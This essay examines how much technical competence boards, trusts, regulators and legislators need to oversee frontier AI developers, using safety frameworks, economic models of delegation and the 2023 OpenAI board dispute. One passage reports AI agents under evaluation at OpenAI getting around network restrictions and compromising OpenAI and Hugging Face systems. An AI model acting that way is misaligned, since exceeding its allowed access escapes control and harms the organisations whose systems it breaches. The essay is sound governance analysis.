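# How much technical competence oversight bodies need to govern frontier AI

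## Who oversees frontier AI, and what competence means here

Oversight of frontier AI is the supervision of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The overseers are directors, trustees, legislators and regulators, who do not run the companies day to day. Few have trained a model, and almost all know less about the systems than the staff they supervise. How much that matters depends on the task. A director voting on whether to release a model needs different knowledge from a legislator drafting an accident-reporting requirement, and each can rely on others for some of that knowledge.

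Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots.) They chose "could" deliberately, because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, and they wanted safeguards to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. The term is commonly used more loosely for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Under either definition, the models covered keep changing, so what an overseer learned about last year's models may not hold for this year's.

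An oversight body is a group formally responsible for supervising a developer without running it. Most of what such a body knows about a model comes from documents the developer wrote.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with one. Most frameworks use thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, has a threshold for models that can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and it commits not to deploy a model past that point until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Fewer frameworks include the more expensive commitments. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve, conditions for halting a deployment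 in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies began publishing these rules voluntarily, but California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish them.

Developers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something dangerous, or does so when given the chance. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Such scores still need interpreting. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

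The public mostly sees these results in a system card, which a developer publishes at release to report a model's tests and safeguards. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces the steps between a developer's first concern about a capability and the published card. The developer sets a threshold, tests the model, designs safeguards, reviews the results internally and then chooses what to disclose. By then the developer has made many choices that readers cannot see. Some companies now also write a fuller document. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's risk reports should be more thorough than its system cards and explain the reasoning about overall risk. At least 200 employees see the final text without redactions, but the public version may be redacted.

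### The bodies and their powers

Six kinds of body oversee frontier AI, and their powers come from very different sources. Statute provides the firmest authority, and California's Attorney General enforces one such law, SB 53, through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release under a board resolution. In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company promised a contract to back that resolution. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing. The trust's say over who reviews risk reports is weaker because it comes from Anthropic's voluntary framework, which the board can rewrite after consulting the trust.

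A testing institute may have no power over developers. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, listed the tasks of Britain's institute as evaluating advanced models, driving safety research and exchanging information.

| Kind of body | Example | What it can legally do | Who advises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Anthropic's board of directors | Direct the company; approve changes to its safety framework | Executives, the officer responsible for the framework, the trust |
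| Board safety committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit it | Company leadership, which briefs it on evaluations |
| Independent trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors; request outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers | The company, through regular briefings; outside reviewers |
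| Legislature | California Legislature | Pass binding law, such as SB 53 | Legislative staff, advocacy groups, expert reports |
| Regulator | California Attorney General | Seek civil penalties for breaches of SB 53 | Its own lawyers; experts at OpenAI's expense when it reviews certain corporate changes |
| Government testing institute | UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | Test models and do research; its listed tasks include no power to block a release | Its own technical staff |

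Legislators take advice from people with a stake in the outcome. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the source of the bill, and according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener then amended it to incorporate the findings of an expert report. The dependence is closer inside companies, where a board, committee or trust gets much of its technical advice from the organisation it supervises.

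This is why lawyers and economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to pass to whoever holds the information. A committee that may halt a release, but hears about the tests only from executives who want to ship, has formal authority but possibly little real authority. One remedy is information rights, which are enforceable claims to see documents, question staff and hear of incidents. The chair of OpenAI's committee has some of these rights. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the chair may attend every board and committee meeting of OpenAI's for-profit company and receives whatever that board regularly receives. Another remedy is an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices.

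### Three kinds of competence

People who say that a board "lacks technical expertise" can mean at least three things, and a flaw in some of Anthropic's model tests helps to distinguish them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Anthropic disclosed the gap and judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

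An overseer with AI literacy who receives a report with that gap will understand that the model scored below the threshold, and may well ask whether the testers tried hard enough. AI literacy is enough knowledge to follow a briefing and ask relevant questions, but not to check the answers, so the overseer could not verify a "yes".

Evaluative competence is the ability to judge whether someone else's technical evidence supports a conclusion, and whether that person is reliable. An overseer who has it notices which techniques the testing team left out, knows that a low score without them is weak evidence, and sends the report back. The overseer also notes whether the team admitted the gap without being asked.

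Practitioner competence is the ability to build, train or test frontier models oneself. Someone with this skill could add the missing techniques and run the test again.

These kinds of competence do not seem to form a ranking with the practitioner's at the top. A superb engineer may know nothing about pathogens, or may never have had to decide how much a safety argument proves. In its written criteria for outside reviewers of its risk reports, Anthropic asked for experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and stressed knowledge of how they can mislead. That is evaluative competence, although reviewers will often have acquired it by doing the practical work.

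Overseers probably need more evaluative competence than they used to. Earlier editions of Anthropic's framework attached a specific list of controls to each safety level, and a director with AI literacy can ask whether each control is in place. For future levels of capability, Anthropic has dropped the lists as too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, and it concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Overseers can't evaluate such an argument with a checklist, so they have to assess its reasoning and decide whether it is convincing.

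### What competence gets mistaken for

Independence, legal power, time and staff are separate from all three kinds of competence, yet accounts of failed oversight often fail to distinguish them. For example, two accounts of the Boeing 737 MAX draw different lessons. Reuel and colleagues stress knowledge. They say that engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of a piece of flight software, and that the agency wrongly classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, stress independence, noting that the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and that two crashes killed 346 people. Both accounts can be true, and Reuel and colleagues also mention industry pressure and scarce resources. But the remedies differ. Better-trained engineers would not have helped much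 if the agency had kept delegating the checks, and it could not have done those checks well itself without people who understood the software.

Legal power does not guarantee effective supervision either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them, and voiced concerns for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

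Even people with strong technical skills can be slow to recognise a problem. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN scientific panel, report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. These insiders had all the technical skills an overseer would need, and they still took about two months. A part-time committee would probably not have been faster. Outside reviewers also have limited time. Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days and does not yet promise that they will finish before its board and trust review the same report.

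Staffing is perhaps the easiest item on the list to overlook. A regulator with one excellent specialist can read one developer's evidence closely, but with twelve published frameworks and a steady stream of releases, most of the evidence would go unread.

### What counts as meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the body learns of important facts, can judge them, and can change the outcome. An outsider with access to the records could check all three. They could compare the date when the developer's staff knew of a serious incident with the date when the body did. They could also check whether the body has ever found a weakness in the evidence that management had not pointed out, and whether a decision has ever changed because the body objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop power that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They think a count of decisions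 that changed after a challenge is more informative than a count of stops, since frequent stops may only mean that earlier controls are poor.

A body that fails any one of the three tests risks providing symbolic oversight, which looks like supervision but does not affect what the overseen organisation does.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while it can still change the result, with accountability for failing to do so. The conditions they name are information, authority, independence and time. They leave out competence, though elsewhere they treat the ability to check as a separate capacity that belongs to evaluators. That omission is open to question, because a director could have all four and still approve a release based on tests that left out the techniques described above. Equally, expertise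 doesn't help a body that never hears of the incident. Extra competence helps most where the body already has good information and some power to act, and it may help very little where either is absent.

### The main positions

Some hold that experts must sit on the oversight body itself. OpenAI, for example, chose Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, to chair its safety committee. Others think generalists with good advisers are enough. Anthropic's trust roughly follows this model, with four members who come from global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Reuel and colleagues argue that governments must build their own expertise because they need it to set priorities, turn them into verifiable requirements and enforce those requirements. Advocates of private auditing want specialist firms to do the technical work, for example through "regulatory markets", in which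 developers buy supervision from private companies that governments license and supervise. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to saying that power and independence matter more than knowledge, since an evaluator who works on site and has a right to publish still cannot stop anything.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic's trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Someone who trusts well-advised generalists could accept that description, while someone who wants experts on the body would consider it a serious criticism. Both would agree that somebody has to be able to tell good safety evidence from bad, but they disagree about whether the voting members need that ability themselves or can safely rely on a more knowledgeable adviser.

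## When a body can rely on people who know more than it does

People routinely rely on experts who know more than they do. Judges, for example, rely on forensic scientists and are not expected to be able to sequence DNA themselves. Whether such reliance is safe depends on what the expert wants, what the listener can check and how much harm a mistake would do. Economists and philosophers have worked out these conditions with some precision, but not with AI in mind, and their assumptions do not all fit an AI developer and its board equally well.

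### How an uninformed board loses a decision it has the right to make

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how real authority slips away from the person who has formal authority. In their model a principal has the right to decide, and an agent looks for projects and recommends one. A board and its management are one of the pairs they had in mind. Both sides put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and either may fail. Call E the probability that the principal succeeds and e the probability that the agent does. A principal who succeeds picks her favourite project, worth B to her. When only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and it measures how well his favourite serves her interests. She approves it, because αB is better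 than nothing and a blind choice could turn out much worse. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose a board forms its own informed view on one decision in five, while management is informed on nine in ten. Management then effectively makes 72% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), although the board could overrule any of them. This happens without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because approving management's proposals is the board's best move given what it knows. Approving them does little harm if α is close to 1.

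In the model, principals investigate less when the stakes are low, when they trust the agent's aims, when they expect the agent to be well informed, and when they are overloaded or short of time. In Aghion and Tirole's version with a deadline, the principal can start checking only after she sees the proposal, and the time she spends checking shortens the product's useful life. The shorter that life is, the less thoroughly she checks. This problem is acute for the boards of frontier developers, which often replace an AI model within months. Aghion and Tirole also remark that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

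Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, which is why she gives in when she is uninformed. A board deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous model can't assume that. They address this case in a footnote. If one of the serious projects would harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. So even an uninformed board has some leverage if it refuses by default. But this works only if the agent's information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it instantly and at no cost. Safety evidence rarely meets that standard. A board can easily confirm a model's score, but it needs skill to notice gaps in the testing, such as the techniques that Anthropic's testers left out.

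The model also assumes that each side learns either everything or nothing. A developer's staff usually know only part of the truth about a new AI system, so however high α is, they may recommend release in good faith and be wrong.

Aghion and Tirole found that well-informed principals also have a drawback, because agents who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding things out. This applies mainly to the search for new projects. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, Aghion and Tirole say that closer checking simply makes agents behave better. Checking whether a developer has put its promised safeguards in place looks more like the embezzlement case, so the drawback seems a weak argument against having expert boards do it.

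### What an interested adviser will reveal

A board that knows too little can ask people who know more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much it will learn if those people want a different outcome than it does. A sender knows one fact, represented as a point on a scale, and sends a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

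Suppose, for example, that a board relies on an executive to report a model's risk, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The board wants precautions that match the risk, the executive wants them 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The board can't rely on exact reports, because if it believed them, the executive would understate each risk by 0.1, the board would learn to add 0.1 back, and the executive would understate by more. A coarser report can still be credible. With these numbers, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for risks below 0.7 and "high" for risks above it. The board sets precautions at the average risk for each range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". An executive who sees a risk of exactly 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, halfway between those two levels, and so gains nothing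 by switching messages.

Even an honest "low" could therefore describe a model with a risk of 0.65. If the difference in preferences falls to 0.02, up to five messages become possible. If it is 0.25 or more, the board learns nothing from the executive.

These results assume that the sender knows the truth, that the truth can be placed on a single scale, that the receiver can't check anything, and that lying carries no penalty. None of these assumptions quite holds for an AI company. Risks come in several kinds, staff are often unsure, and an executive who misleads directors may lose a job or face a lawsuit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who can lie but face a penalty for it. They inflate their claims, and a sophisticated receiver discounts them. The board has to know how badly the executive wants to ship to discount by the right amount. If it underestimates this,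 it will discount too little, however well it understands the technology.

Executives can also make it harder for a board to investigate for itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with formal authority never loses by helping the principal learn more, but an agent without it may, because the principal might use what she learns to overrule him. If their interests are far enough apart, he withholds information that would make her investigation easier. A board will then get the least voluntary help from the managers it most needs to watch, which is a good reason to give it information rights.

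The board can rely more on people who know more than it does when it can verify their evidence. In models of verifiable disclosure, an adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them, so a sceptical listener assumes the worst about anything missing. A developer with excellent test results will show them. One with fairly good results must then show them too, or the board will assume they are poor. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of results, down to the worst.

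*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision-maker can do well with evidence from people who have a stake in the decision. A single interested party may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. This is a demanding standard for a director with only AI literacy, because directors can be suspicious about a missing test only if they know that somebody could have run it.

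Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally make up for a decision-maker's ignorance, though many people believe it does in a trial. Competition can reduce or remove the need for knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. For this to work, whatever the truth is, somebody who knows it must want the right decision and be able to prove the case for it.

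A developer's board rarely hears from an informed opponent. The people with full access to the test results mostly work for the developer, and many own shares in it. Critics and competitors would argue the other side but can't see the data. And a board or trust concerned with public safety is trying to protect people who have no part in the argument. The closest thing to an informed opponent is probably a safety team that disagrees with the executives, if it can take its evidence to the board without their permission. Outside evaluators with good access can sometimes fill this role too.

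### The cost of misjudging an evaluator

A body that relies on an evaluator needs to know how good the evaluator is, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for frontier models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of 100, and delaying a safe one causes a loss of 5. Releasing a safe model or delaying an unsafe one causes no loss.

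With no adviser, the body can either release everything or delay everything. Releasing everything leads to an average loss of 10 (0.1 × 100), and delaying everything leads to an average loss of 4.5 (0.9 × 5), so an ignorant body should delay.

If the body also has an evaluator who catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, it can delay whatever the evaluator flags and release the rest. The 20% of unsafe models that the evaluator misses add 2 to the expected loss per model (0.1 × 0.2 × 100), and false alarms add 0.45 (0.9 × 0.1 × 5). The total, 2.45, is a little over half the expected loss from always delaying.

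If the evaluator instead catches only 20% of unsafe models, but the body still believes the figure is 80%, the expected loss from false alarms stays at 0.45 while the loss from misses rises to 8 (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). The total is 8.45, much more than the body would lose with no adviser.

| What the body does | Unsafe models released, per 100 models | Safe models delayed, per 100 models | Average cost per model |
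|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Delays everything | 0 | 90 | 4.50 |
| Follows an evaluator who catches 80% | 2 | 9 | 2.45 |
| Follows an evaluator who catches 20%, believing it is 80% | 8 | 9 | 8.45 |

The weak evaluator does damage only because the body overestimates how reliable they are. A body that knew the true figure would ignore the evaluator's clearances and keep delaying, for a loss of 4.5. The body must therefore be able to judge how reliable its sources are, even if it leaves all the testing to them.

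That judgement doesn't have to be exact. With these numbers, following an evaluator's advice is better than delaying everything if the evaluator catches more than about 60% of unsafe models. A body that can't tell which of the two evaluators it has should follow the advice only if it is at least two-thirds sure it has the good one. Judging whether a source meets a threshold like this takes evaluative competence, but nobody on the body has to run the tests.

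The body also cannot judge an evaluator by how many models it flags. Out of 100 models, the good evaluator flags 17 and the weak one flags 11, so both find problems and both clear most models. But about 2% of the models the good evaluator clears are unsafe, compared with about 9% for the weak one, and the body may not discover this until a model has done harm.

### Deciding whom to believe

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policy makers consider almost the same five things,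 and it describes doing so as an everyday social judgement about whom to believe.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can't check most of the premises without knowing the field. Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since a well-coached speaker has both. A director with little technical knowledge could use this method by writing down each objection from the safety team and checking whether management answered it.

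But the method needs two experts who disagree, which is the situation Goldman's discussion starts from. A board often hears only one recommendation, which management settled on before the meeting. The directors then have no debate to follow and may not know that anyone disagreed.

Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, hearing a thousand followers adds no evidence. Goldman argues that when one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if the second would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. One exception is a follower who chose the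 guru after carefully comparing several, which does give the novice some reason to trust the guru. The practical advice for a board changes little. Three reviewers who have all read the same company report and run no tests of their own provide much less evidence than three independent reports would.

Credentials depend on the judgement of whoever awarded them, so they are most useful in fields where the certifying institutions have earned trust. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities is a young field, and a doctorate in machine learning is weak evidence that someone can design such a test well.

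An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, since the companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, but a difference that large should make a reader careful. A board can ask who pays the evaluator, who can end the contract and whether the evaluator hopes for more work. It will have more trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares, such as overstating how much its tests prove.

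Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence about which experts to trust. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, if an evaluator predicts that users will get around an AI model's safeguard within a month, a board can check a month later whether they did. Claims that a model is too weak to help with a biological attack are much harder to score, because attacks are rare and a year without one proves little. A board could build track records faster by giving evaluators models with deliberately planted faults and seeing how many they find, although evaluators may be better at finding planted faults than real ones.

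Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". A strong expert gets the main questions in a field right, while a weak expert may not, but knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers think of it. A director who knows which tests exist, and why some researchers distrust them, is an expert in the weak sense. That seems a realistic aim for a part-time board member, and it would help a good deal in being as sceptical as Milgrom and Roberts require.

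A novice using these methods may be no better at judging track records or spotting hidden dependence than at judging the science. Goldman called his conclusion mixed. He rejected the view that a layperson's trust must be blind, but also called the position of many novices daunting.

### What raises or lowers the competence a body needs

An adviser's conflict of interest raises the competence a body needs, because the body has to work out how far to discount the advice. Another way to deal with the conflict is to change who selects and pays the adviser, or to give the safety staff direct access to the board. Either change narrows the difference in preferences that makes advice less precise in Crawford and Sobel's model. A body that can't make its members more expert may still be able to make these changes.

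An oversight body needs less technical competence when the claims it relies on can be verified. An ordinary auditor can check whether a company has encrypted its model's files, but somebody has to judge how far the tests support a claim that the model would not deceive its users under pressure. Developers can make claims of the second kind checkable by writing down before a test what result would count as a failure. The directors then need help once, to decide whether the standard is sensible, and afterwards they can see for themselves whether the model met it.

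Additional sources help if their errors are independent. Suppose the body in the worked example consults two evaluators, each of whom catches 80% of unsafe models, and delays a release if either objects. If their errors are independent, the average loss falls from 2.45 to about 1.26, but if the second evaluator only repeats the first, it stays at 2.45. Two independent evaluators who catch 20% each still leave an average loss of about 7.26, well above the loss from delaying everything, so the body still needs to ask whether either evaluator is any good. Adding informants can also make things worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes a case in which disclosing verifiable information is costly and each informant reveals less because others might reveal it instead. A board that commissions several reviews should therefore make somebody clearly responsible for each question.

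Reversibility limits the harm a wrong judgement can do. If the developer can withdraw an unsafe model quickly, releasing one might cause a loss of 20 instead of 100. The average loss is then 2 from releasing everything and 2.05 from following the weak evaluator, so the mistake about the evaluator, which caused such a large loss before, hardly matters. Developers can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded. Switching a model off also limits the damage only if someone notices the harm early. A body that relies on reversibility therefore needs prompt news of incidents more than a deep understanding of the tests before release.

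The requirement also depends on how much time the body has. With more time, it can ask for a missing test, find a second evaluator or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. If waiting does little harm, it can also manage without advice. If delaying a safe model meant a loss of 2 instead of 5, delaying every model would bring an average loss of only 1.8, compared with 2.18 from following even the good evaluator. The loss is seldom that small for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. When management brings a release to the board a few days before the planned launch, the directors must either accept an expensive delay or trust somebody's word, with very little time to check whether that person is reliable.

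## Finding out what the developer is doing: OpenAI's board to November 2023

Before directors can judge a model's safety tests, they have to know that the model exists, whether anyone has reviewed it and when the company plans to release it. Several former directors of OpenAI say that in 2022 and 2023 they often did not know these things. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. The episode is unusually well documented because lawyers questioned directors and executives under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had sued Altman and the company in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission.

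### A board with a leading researcher on it

At the time a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and the nonprofit's six directors oversaw both.

| Director | Main job | Technical background | Part in the vote of 16 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Technology investor; formerly ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator | Lost his job and his seat |
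| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Software engineer; co-founder | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Leading AI researcher; co-founder | Voted for dismissal |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Software engineer and technology executive | Voted for dismissal |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | AI policy researcher | Voted for dismissal |
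| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | AI educator | Voted for dismissal |

Ignorance of AI can't explain what went wrong, because the board included people who knew the field well. Sutskever had exceptional practitioner competence, and Toner spent most of her time at Georgetown on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's trial report, *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. But the directors with hands-on experience of frontier models, Sutskever and Brockman, were executives who worked under Altman. The outside directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, did not automatically know what the insiders knew. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that for most of 2023 he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently", and that he had not dealt with McCauley frequently either.

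### What the outside directors did not know

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in an interview covered by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Shivon Zilis, an AI investor who sat on the board until 2023, testified that the entire board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been launched without any communication to the board, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Her testimony calls for caution because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, though she also considered Altman a friend. "Entire board" can't be quite literal, since Altman ran the company and the other executives on the board presumably knew of the launch. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and management may not have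 expected it to matter much. Even so, management had decided what was important enough to tell the outside directors.

The board also lacked information about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The same account says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval and that Altman did not tell the board. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said that he did not benefit from it.

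The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023, most clearly shows what the directors could not check. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety panel. She said he was not telling the truth. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model. Sutskever's deposition indicates that the model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo.

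Toner, by contrast, testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the panel's review, and that Altman told the board it needed none. In a memo to the outside directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying about the matter, but he conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model. Years later, Murati, a former chief technology officer, and Toner, a former director, have given conflicting evidence under oath about whether a safety review took place. Murati now runs a rival AI company and Toner lost her board seat in the affair, but bias hardly explains the contradiction, because both are critical of Altman. A dated record of the panel's decision would have settled the question quickly.

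Toner told her interviewer that the directors did nothing for so long because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. Any one incident could have been a misunderstanding, but the directors drew their conclusion from the pattern, and they could check some of it by talking to each other. McCauley accused Altman of misleading another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and she knew firsthand what she had wanted. She testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

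### The dismissal and its reversal

Sutskever testified that he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. He considered it impossible until departures from the board left a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In autumn 2023 he took his concerns to Toner and then to the other outside directors, who asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions go away.

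The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to several other people he named as witnesses. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they had. The outside directors did talk to Murati themselves, so their two main sources were Murati and Sutskever, who largely repeated her. This is close to the problem Goldman described with the guru and his followers. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

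On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him by video call the next day. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. At one meeting Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

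The directors were reluctant to explain Altman's removal, probably in part because they depended on inside sources. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how Murati supplied much of the material for the memo and then publicly supported Altman's return. Without her, the directors had no senior executive willing to confirm their serious accusations in public. Murati, however, had pressed the board for a fuller justification, and she testified that its process was neither transparent nor trustworthy and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

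Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave, with Murati's name first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned the following week. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Altman's answer, the law firm's review and the verdict

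Altman denies that he is dishonest. In May 2026 he told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). These general denials don't settle what he told the board about any particular model.

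The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal between December 2023 and March 2024. Two directors from the reconstituted board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the firm. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the board had acted in good faith without anticipating some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). They also found that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported. A board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so this finding supports neither side very strongly. The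 Fortune article also reported a finding more damaging to the old board, that the directors had not let Altman respond to their concerns before they acted.

OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers dealt with the three features or the test in India. Zilis testified that this bothered her more than anything else about the aftermath. According to the summary, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Toner has also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. These statements are consistent with the former directors' many complaints about missed safety reviews if the board had reached no view on whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous but had stopped believing what its chief executive told it about the reviews.

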